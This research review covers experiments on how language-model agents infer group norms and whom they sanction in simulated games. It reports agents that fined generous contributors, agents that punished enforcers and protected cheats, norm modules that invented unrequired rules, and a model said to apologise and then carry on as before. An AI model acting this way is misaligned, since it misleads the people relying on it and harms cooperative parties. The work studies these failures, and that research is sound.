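In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, a newcomer and two members of a community answer 50 difficult multiple-choice exam questions, discussing each over three rounds. No leader announces the community's norm. If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the members share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise, each replies "No response." On the first questions the newcomer mostly watches the members talk to each other, and by the last question it always takes part. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also answered more questions correctly, which gives a newcomer good reason to learn it.

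Of the 48 norms, 38 concern ordinary wording and formatting, such as including a check mark, writing fewer than 30 words or using "true" exactly twice. The other ten use invented words. One requires a message to begin with "gramblix", and another requires "drendal" in place of every "and".

Wynn and colleagues chose these norms so that a model could not know them from training. That is convincing for "gramblix" but less so for norms such as opening with "Great question!" or including the phrase "As an AI language model", which language models have often done unprompted. Among the norms reported individually, newcomers most often followed the one requiring at least three paragraphs (66%), but many of them might have written that much anyway.

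A refusal gives the newcomer less information than NormGym's red cross. The cross appears immediately after a single move, while a refusal follows a whole message and doesn't identify the rule that was broken. Most of these norms also require something rather than forbid it, so the newcomer usually has to work out which of many possible things its message left out. The members never break the norm, so the newcomer never sees anyone else refused and has to learn from its own failures and from what the members write to each other.

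A more direct signal would probably help, as plain complaints did in Jacniacki and Bilski's group chats. Some of their scenarios also begin with another member breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it. Adding such a scene to the debates would show how much newcomers gain from watching a public sanction.

### Memory alone, and four modules

Wynn and colleagues first tested a newcomer with only a memory. Its prompt included a record of its last ten discussions, with its own messages and the replies. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. They concluded that an agent needs some explicit component for norms.

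But the memory-only newcomer's prompt, which tells it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others won't engage, also never mentions a norm, whereas three of the four modules have explicit instructions to look for one. In Winiarek and colleagues' chats, a single sentence suggesting that there might be a norm more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance. The same sentence had no effect on the much smaller Qwen2.5-72B, so it might not help every newcomer here. Adding it to the memory-only prompt would separate the benefit of having a module from the benefit of being told there might be a norm.

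Each module edits the newcomer's draft before the members see it. The newcomer runs on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, but the module can use a more powerful one.

- Direct Edit receives transcripts of the members' conversations and rewrites the draft to match their way of communicating. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first summarises the rule in a sentence or two, again from members' conversations, and then edits the draft to follow that summary.
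- Theory of Mind compares the members' messages with the newcomer's. It records its own best guess and what it is unsure of, estimates what each member believes the norm to be and whether that member is enforcing it, and combines these into a revised guess.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them.

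| Module | Model inside it | Messages that followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Average of three models | 61% |
| Infer + Edit | Qwen3 8B | 6% |
| Infer + Edit | GPT-5 Nano | 12% |
| Infer + Edit | Gemma 4 31B | 63% |
| Theory of Mind and Contrastive | Average of both modules and three models | about 48% |

The last figure is inferred from the averages that Wynn and colleagues report for each model across modules: 69% for Gemma, 36% for Qwen and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. If the four modules count equally in these averages, Theory of Mind and Contrastive must together average about 48%. In a smaller test on six norms, with Qwen inside the module, the figures were 20% for Theory of Mind and 2% for Infer + Edit. Adding a step that estimated what members thought the newcomer knew raised the Theory of Mind figure only to 21%.

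Direct Edit, the module with the highest average, therefore copies what members do and learns nothing from refusals. Copying works very well when members' messages contain no distracting habits, and a wrong summary of the rule can only interfere with it. This probably explains why Infer + Edit did so badly with the weaker models.

These rates understate what newcomers knew by the end, because they average over all 50 questions, including the early ones, when newcomers were still learning. NormGym, by contrast, tests models after the learning period.

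### Easy and hard norms

The type of norm mattered about as much as the module. Newcomers followed norms that need one small insertion 61% of the time, and norms that govern a whole message 32% of the time. They used a word at least the required number of times in 42% of messages, but exactly the required number of times in only 17%. Such failures do not prove that a module misunderstood the norm, because a model that knows it must write "true" exactly twice can still lose count.

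Other differences are harder to explain. When Direct Edit used Qwen, it began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time under that norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time under an otherwise identical one. Wynn and colleagues suggest that details such as how a model splits words, or which examples it happened to see, may matter as much as how complex a norm is.

Some failures may come from the modules' instructions. With Qwen, Contrastive never included a star emoji when the norm required one. Its editing prompt calls for plain text with "no special characters", but a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. Theory of Mind is told to ignore differences in length, which rules out the correct answer when the norm is to write fewer than 30 words. It must also check that every newcomer message breaks the rule it has inferred, so a correct rule fails once the newcomer starts complying.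 According to the paper's appendix, these instructions can be inappropriate.

### Copying the members' habits

In the next experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce, such as adding a star to every message or using the invented word "velmish". They measured over-imitation, the share of messages in which the newcomer copied at least one of these habits.

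Newcomers that followed the norm better also over-imitated more. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the members' habits were a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module produced a rule that every message must contain all four, with a made-up purpose for each, such as using stars for secondary points in lists. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, the modules that use sanctions, copied the members' habits somewhat less than the others did. Sanctions thus seem to help separate what a group requires from what its members merely do, which is the task where they should be most useful.

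Many newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the norm. This comparison is biased toward habits, because there were three habits and only one norm. A newcomer that reproduced each of these four features in half of its messages, independently of the others, would follow the norm 50% of the time and copy at least one habit 88% of the time. It might also write "side" without copying anybody.

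Copying also carried no penalty in this experiment, so a newcomer that isn't sure whether the lightning bolt or the star earns a reply can include both. This is sensible, but a newcomer that always includes all four features always gets a reply and never learns which one mattered. It could find out in two messages. It would include two of the four features in the first message, and whether it got a reply would show which pair contains the norm. It would then include one feature from that pair in the second. None of the modules has instructions to experiment like this.

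### When copying is costly

A fairer test of whether newcomers can tell norms from habits gives them a reason not to copy everything members do. Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members wordy habits. One habit was to open with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another was to open with an alliterative sentence for each letter of the alphabet. At five words per sentence, those 26 sentences would take 130 of the 200 words.

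A newcomer that understood the norm should have dropped the sonnets. Instead, nearly every combination of module and model did much worse at both answering questions and following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model inside a module, both measures fell by more than half with every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning is indiscriminate imitation. They contrast this with children, who copy pointless actions less when they lose something by doing so.

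The word limit could also lower scores by itself. The newcomer has to fit its reasoning, answer and the norm into 200 words, and a module that shortens a draft may cut the wrong part. The limit may not have changed much for the newcomer, whose published prompt already asks for fewer than 200 words, but the published editing prompts contain no such limit. The habits changed along with the limit. A lightning bolt is harder to notice in a transcript full of sonnets than in one with a few stars, so newcomers may have followed the norm less because they never found it. Running the same limit with no habits, and the same habits with no limit, would separate these explanations.

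Part of Wynn and colleagues' evidence that newcomers kept copying is that the drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most before. This is suggestive, but counting the sonnets would be more direct.

### Imitation or inference?

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) supports the view that models mainly imitate, though it studies another kind of learning, in which models see a record of earlier attempts at a task and the rewards they earned. The models improved by imitating the attempts, and the rewards made little or no difference. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote short programs, its average score was 0.245 with its own record, 0.243 with a shuffled one, and 0.122 with a record from a different task. If models treat sanctions the same way, they will learn what members' messages look like but little about what the members enforce.

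NormGym's distractor test suggests the opposite, since GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of eight norms when all the other agents had an irrelevant habit. But the two tests differ in several ways.

| | Debates | NormGym |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | Qwen3 8B, GPT-5 Nano or Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Norms tested | Not chosen for earlier success | Eight that the model had already mastered |
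| Irrelevant habits | Several, from the same list as the norm, each belonging to one member | One, of a different kind from the norm, shared by all members |
| Sanction | A refusal that only the newcomer receives | A public mark on anyone who breaks the norm |
| What counts as failure | Copying a habit | Breaking the norm or missing a goal |

The last row resolves much of the disagreement. In NormGym, a model that learned the norm and also copied everyone's pauses could still score 100% if it reached its goals in time, but in the debates it would count as over-imitating. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, so it was not just copying whatever stood out. However, the many invented rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs suggest that stronger models also have trouble leaving out things that aren't part of the norm.

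The Theory of Mind module's description of the lightning-bolt norm contained the right rule along with three wrong ones. These models are better described as detecting what members do but failing to discard the parts that don't matter. It is therefore too strong to say that they imitate and do not infer. Weaker models seem to fail more often, but no experiment has yet given the same test to both weak and strong models.

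The debates contained evidence for discarding the habits. The two members share their reasoning with each other even though only one of them writes "velmish", so the word cannot be a condition for getting an answer. An observer could work this out from a single conversation if it knew who wrote each message, but the Theory of Mind module pools the members' messages without labelling the speakers. Restoring the labels would be an easy way to find out whether the module fails to reason about the evidence or never receives it.

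## Whom agents punish when the choice is theirs

A newcomer can learn cooperation from a record of sanctions only if the sanctions fall on uncooperative acts. NormGym's café and Köster and colleagues' berry game ensure this by marking every violator. Agents that choose their own targets are less reliable. Some groups of language models have punished their most generous members, and in other groups, cheaters have punished anyone who punished cheating.

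### Paying the cleaners

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) uses sanctions to get simulated individuals to share out unrewarding work. A hundred of them live on a grid and learn by trial and error which job to do. In one game, foragers find food alone, while hunters earn more but need enough neighbours to hunt with them. Waste and attacks can take away everyone's food, but the cleaners who remove waste and the soldiers who stop attacks earn nothing.

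After each choice of job, neighbours take points from one another or give them, according to a table with one entry for every pair of jobs. In one table, a hunter takes 2.28 points from each neighbouring forager and gives 0.57 to each cleaner and 0.42 to each soldier. Hunting earns up to 6 points, but in that version of the game waste can reduce that by 3.2. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters would receive 4.56 points. If it switched to hunting and nobody else cleaned nearby, it would soon earn at most 2.8.

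The individuals choose their jobs, but they all have to follow the table. A search program writes the table. It starts with random entries and keeps any change that raises the group's average income after subtracting a small amount for each rule. The sanctions are well aimed because the program discards tables with poorly aimed sanctions.

Groups with these tables earned more than groups of selfish learners, who all became foragers, and more than groups of learners that maximised their neighbours' income. They also came closest to the upper limit that Yaman and colleagues found by assigning the jobs directly. But in two versions of a second game, about herders who share a pasture, most searches failed to find a workable table. Only 4 of 30 succeeded in one version and 7 of 30 in the other. Average income in both versions was higher without the charge for each rule, so the charge was probably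 too high for them.

### The price of punishing a cooperator

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let each agent decide whether to punish. Five reinforcement learners play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting but both would be better off if both cooperated. After each round, agents can punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in somebody else's game (third-party punishment), or either, depending on the experiment. They can punish cooperators as well as defectors, on these terms:

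| Target | Punisher's reward, first scheme | Punisher's reward, second scheme | Punisher's reputation | Target's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | −3 | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Cooperator | −10 | −10 | −3 | −3 |

Cooperating also raises an agent's reputation by 1, and defecting lowers it by 1. In some experiments agents choose their partners and can see everyone's reputation when they do. Under the first scheme, an agent can gain only a good reputation and better behaviour later from punishing a defector.

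Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each experiment 20 times. Direct punishment increased cooperation, and the increase was larger when agents could choose partners by reputation. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most, but groups with only direct punishment earned significantly more than the others.

Accidental punishment may explain part of this. To keep exploring, the agents make at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random, and half of those are to punish. Even an agent that has learned never to punish cooperators therefore punishes them about 10% of the time, and each accident takes 13 points from the pair. Groups with both kinds of punishment have twice as many chances for such accidents.

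The scoring also favours punishing defectors over cooperators from the start, because someone outside the group had already decided which act was wrong. Punishing a cooperator leaves the punisher 7 points worse off than punishing a defector under the first scheme, and 12 points worse off under the second.

### Punishing whatever hurts the punisher

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method in which nobody tells the agents which acts are wrong. Each agent first trains a detector to predict which of another agent's possible actions would reduce its own reward the most. If there are five possible actions, any action the detector gives a probability above one in five counts as a defection. The detector then stops learning, and a formula imposes penalties automatically. Worse defections bring larger penalties, and the punisher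 loses as much as the target. If punishing another agent has not reduced its defections, the punisher punishes it less often.

Tang and colleagues first analysed a public goods game in which five players each contribute or keep one token. The pot is tripled and split equally, so a player gains 0.4 by keeping the token instead of contributing it. If the other four players each impose a penalty *δ* for keeping it, contributing is the better choice when 4*δ* is greater than 0.4, that is, when *δ* is greater than 0.1. This is Noblit and Hadfield's condition for a stable norm. In simulations, agents needed a somewhat larger penalty. They all cooperated once it reached 0.3, or 0.2 if punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly.

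The method then earned more than all seven methods it was compared with in each of four games with movement. In the Coin Game, each of two agents gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Ordinary learners that could punish never learned to stop taking each other's coins.

The most useful comparison for judging misdirected sanctions replaced the trained detector with an untrained one, so that penalties fell more or less arbitrarily.

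| Group's reward, before penalties | Coin Game | Clearing snow | Hunting | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |

The Coin Game result is ambiguous because the group's total averages zero both when agents grab every coin and when they collect none. A coin of an agent's own colour adds one point to the total, and a coin of the other colour subtracts one.

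The hunting game gives a clearer result. Two agents together can catch a stag for 10 shared points, and one agent alone can catch a hare for 1. A total near zero suggests that the agents had almost stopped hunting, since even selfish agents would catch hares, as ordinary learners did. If three others each impose the full penalty of 0.4, an agent that catches a hare loses 1.2 points, which is more than the hare is worth. Badly aimed sanctions can thus discourage productive work and leave a group worse off than it would be without sanctions.

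CNM agents also did badly in the Coin Game. Both ended up punishing every action to earn the pseudoreward and never learned to collect coins. A classifier trained on a record in which every act is punished learns that every act deserves punishment, so each agent can keep earning the pseudoreward. (Tang and colleagues cite Yaman and colleagues' paper for the method these agents use, but their description fits the CNM.)

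Even a trained detector detects harm to the punisher, not harm to the group. The two coincided in these games, but in a market, a baker with such a detector might punish a rival for selling cheaper bread. The method also stops punishing agents that never improve. This saves the punisher points but misleads newcomers, who would see the worst offender defect repeatedly without punishment.

### Language models that fined contributors

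In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four language models play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and the pay-offs and penalties were the same as in the token game. The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from September 2024. A positive number in the table's second column means that players who contributed more received more punishment.

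| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment per token contributed | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 12.99 | 10.79 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 11.45 | 9.12 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 15.56 | 13.59 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 12.47 | 10.29 |
| 32 | −0.25 | 8.01 | 7.50 |

If the second column counts punishment points, then among players using the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one who gave 10 tokens more than another received about six more points and so lost 18 more tokens. Only the largest model mainly punished low contributors. Contributions were lower with punishment at every model size, whereas in the human experiments Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens.

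People who punish contributors may be taking revenge, but these models were not. How much punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to how much it gave in the next. Two of the three model sizes that punished contributors already showed the pattern in the first round, before any model had been punished. The third, with 7 billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern in that round. Teo considers the whole result on targets unstable and in need of replication.

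The prompt listed what each member had put in the pot and asked for a number from 0 to 10 for each of them, so a small model may have matched larger numbers to larger contributions without disapproving of generosity. One could check this by listing what each member kept instead. If the same models then punished free-riders, they were responding to the size of the numbers. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference to contributions.

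Even the largest model, which chose better targets for punishment, did not raise contributions. Teo argues that these models choose a level of cooperation when they recognise the type of game and hardly revise it afterwards. If so, punishment would have little effect on how much they cooperate.

### Penalties that nobody had to impose

If agents can write their own rules, they can also decide together whom to punish. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents do this. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The groups began without rules, and every ten turns the agents proposed amendments and voted on them. Other groups received rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules and a program kept the versions that scored well.

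In 30 deliberations, agents never proposed spending their own resources to punish each other, but in 29 they adopted some kind of penalty, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little. The simulation did not carry out these deductions. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. However, the adopted penalties suggest that the agents were willing to accept sanctions as long as somebody else imposed them.

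The count of 30 also overstates the evidence. Only ten of the deliberations took place in a public goods game, where agents could pay to punish. Ten others were about trading, which had no such action, and ten were about gathering resources on a grid, where agents could attack or steal. The instructions for the search also list punishment among the available actions. The printed instructions for proposing amendments do not, although the agents had read about punishment in their instructions for playing. A fairer test would include the same list in both sets of instructions.

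The search produced three rules for the public goods game: contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce this to the others, and spend one token on punishing a player who contributed less. Groups with these rules averaged 0.472 on a score that combines wealth, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that deliberated and 0.336 for groups without rules.

The agents hardly used the third rule, which was about punishment. The game removes the poorest player after every tenth round, so the average player is present for 30 of the 40 rounds. A group in which everybody always contributes everything and nobody punishes therefore scores exactly 0.75 on the wealth measure, and the groups with evolved rules averaged 0.744. An agent that obeys an instruction to contribute 10 tokens doesn't need a threat as well. Removing the third rule would show whether the threat of punishment made any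 difference.

Groups without rules seem to have punished more. In another set of runs, the pot was multiplied by 1, so contributing neither created nor destroyed tokens and only punishment could shrink the total. Groups without rules lost about 13% of the total, while groups with evolved rules lost nothing. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in all, so the groups without rules must have spent nearly 60 tokens per game on it. (According to the appendix, there was no conflict in any of these runs, but the scores printed there fit a 13% loss.) The published results do not show whom the groups without rules punished.

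The evolved rules also failed when the pot was multiplied by 0.75, so that every 10 tokens contributed returned only 7.5 to the group. Agents with these rules still contributed everything and scored lowest, at 0.477, compared with 0.513 without rules and 0.536 with deliberation. Under the third rule, players who preserved the group's wealth by keeping their tokens now risked punishment.

### A fishery without a table of pay-offs

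Niranjani and colleagues told their agents exactly how contributions turned into earnings, but Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their language models play villagers who fish in a shared lake. In each round they choose how hard to fish, may name one villager to punish, and revise a personal strategy after seeing how well others did. They also propose and vote on a policy for the whole village. A village collapses when the fish run out or a villager starves, and the runs stop after 50 rounds.

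When fish bred quickly, villages of DeepSeek-R1 agents (January 2025) often lasted close to 50 rounds, while villages of GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) agents lasted about 30. Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design for three of the models. Villages with neither a shared policy nor information about others' success survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only the information survived for 17.6 rounds, and those with only the shared policy survived for 27.1. Seeing how well neighbours are doing can be harmful when the most successful ones are overfishing.

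The experiment provides less evidence about punishment. Gupta and colleagues turned it off only for simpler agents that followed fixed rules, and cooperation among those agents then faded. They do not report whom the language models punished. Comparing each villager's catch with the punishments it received would show whether models choose whom to punish more accurately when they are not looking at a table of contributions.

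### Punishing the punishers

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) looked more closely at who punished whom. They adapted a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1986 studied whether groups need a metanorm that requires members to punish anyone who fails to punish cheating. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* recounts that without the metanorm, punishment first reduced cheating but then became rare, and cheating returned. The metanorm prevented this, but Axelrod had assumed that a single trait determined an agent's willingness to punish both cheats and non-punishers. If the two can evolve separately, the willingness to punish non-punishers tends to disappear.

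In Horiguchi and colleagues' version, seven copies of a GPT-4 model from January 2024 take a test worth about 50 points. An agent can cheat to gain about 30 more, but everybody finds out. The agents then discuss the results, and any of them can give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompts tell each agent how bold and how vengeful to be, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers ran ten games with agents that were both very bold and very vengeful. In two of them, nearly everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were themselves punished because others thought they were disrupting order. In two more, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent who had punished another cheat. In another two, nobody punished anyone.

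Horiguchi and colleagues describe the first of these patterns as a type of metanorm. These agents punished others for enforcing the rule against cheating, which is nearly the opposite of Axelrod's metanorm of punishing those who failed to enforce it. Yet the researchers write in their abstract that the agents formed norms against not punishing. In separate runs where high scorers passed on their traits, boldness and vengefulness settled at moderate levels, and agents punished the remaining cheats.

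### What such a record would teach

A norm learner trained on a record in which contributors are punished would learn that contributing is forbidden. This is an inference, because no study here has trained a learner on the sanctions these groups produced.

If a group punished 30% of high contributors and 10% of low ones, for example, a CNM agent's classifier would mark high contributions as disapproved. The agent would then receive pseudoreward for punishing high contributors, making the next record of punishments even more lopsided, though the classifier would predict the group's punishments correctly throughout.

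In the games where cheats prevailed, a newcomer would see that agents who punish cheats are punished themselves. Whether or not it cheated, it would have learned not to enforce the rule, and the next newcomer would have even less evidence that the rule existed.

A learner could protect itself by giving less weight to punishers with bad motives, as people do. That would help with the cheats, who were protecting other cheats, but not with Teo's players, whose choices did not follow from revenge or any other motive found in the data. A better safeguard might be to record how the group's income changes after each kind of act, since contributing raises it even when contributors suffer. Researchers could test both safeguards by giving some newcomers the logs of Teo's 1.5-billion-parameter players and others the logs of the 32-billion-parameter players, then comparing how much each group contributes.

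### Whose goals are these?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, November 2026) raises an objection to most experiments of this kind. Punishment can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent has a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about. Researchers usually write the stake into the prompt, for example as a number of points to maximise. The results then follow largely from the pay-offs and do not show what stakes the models would bring to a situation without a score.

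The objection applies most clearly to Horiguchi and colleagues, who told their agents to be vengeful. Gupta and colleagues removed the table of pay-offs but still told agents that a villager whose pay-off becomes negative will die. Teo's neutral prompt includes the pay-offs without telling players to maximise them. The objection is weaker there, because the pay-offs cannot explain why the models punished contributors. A player who wanted only tokens would gain nothing by punishing in the last round and, reasoning back from there, would not punish in earlier rounds either.

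Models can also behave differently under the same instructions. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents decided how much to give one another and could spend resources to punish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and earned somewhat more than it did without punishment, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. Both models date from 2024, and the newest model in any of these experiments is from August 2025, so current models may choose their targets quite differently.

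To answer the objection, Anagnou and Salge propose running the same situation with and without explicit pay-offs to show what the model itself contributes. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would then help find the source of that contribution. They also want to remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other to see whether the behaviour persists. Finally, they want to repeat each run to see whether different groups settle on different norms.

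Their example of a situation without a score is an agent that buys supplies for a firm and is told both to get a good deal and to be helpful to the seller's agent. If several such agents could refuse to deal with one another, their refusals would show whom they punish when there are no points to win. Researchers would need to follow what the refused agents did next, because Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may apologise for its behaviour and then carry on as before.
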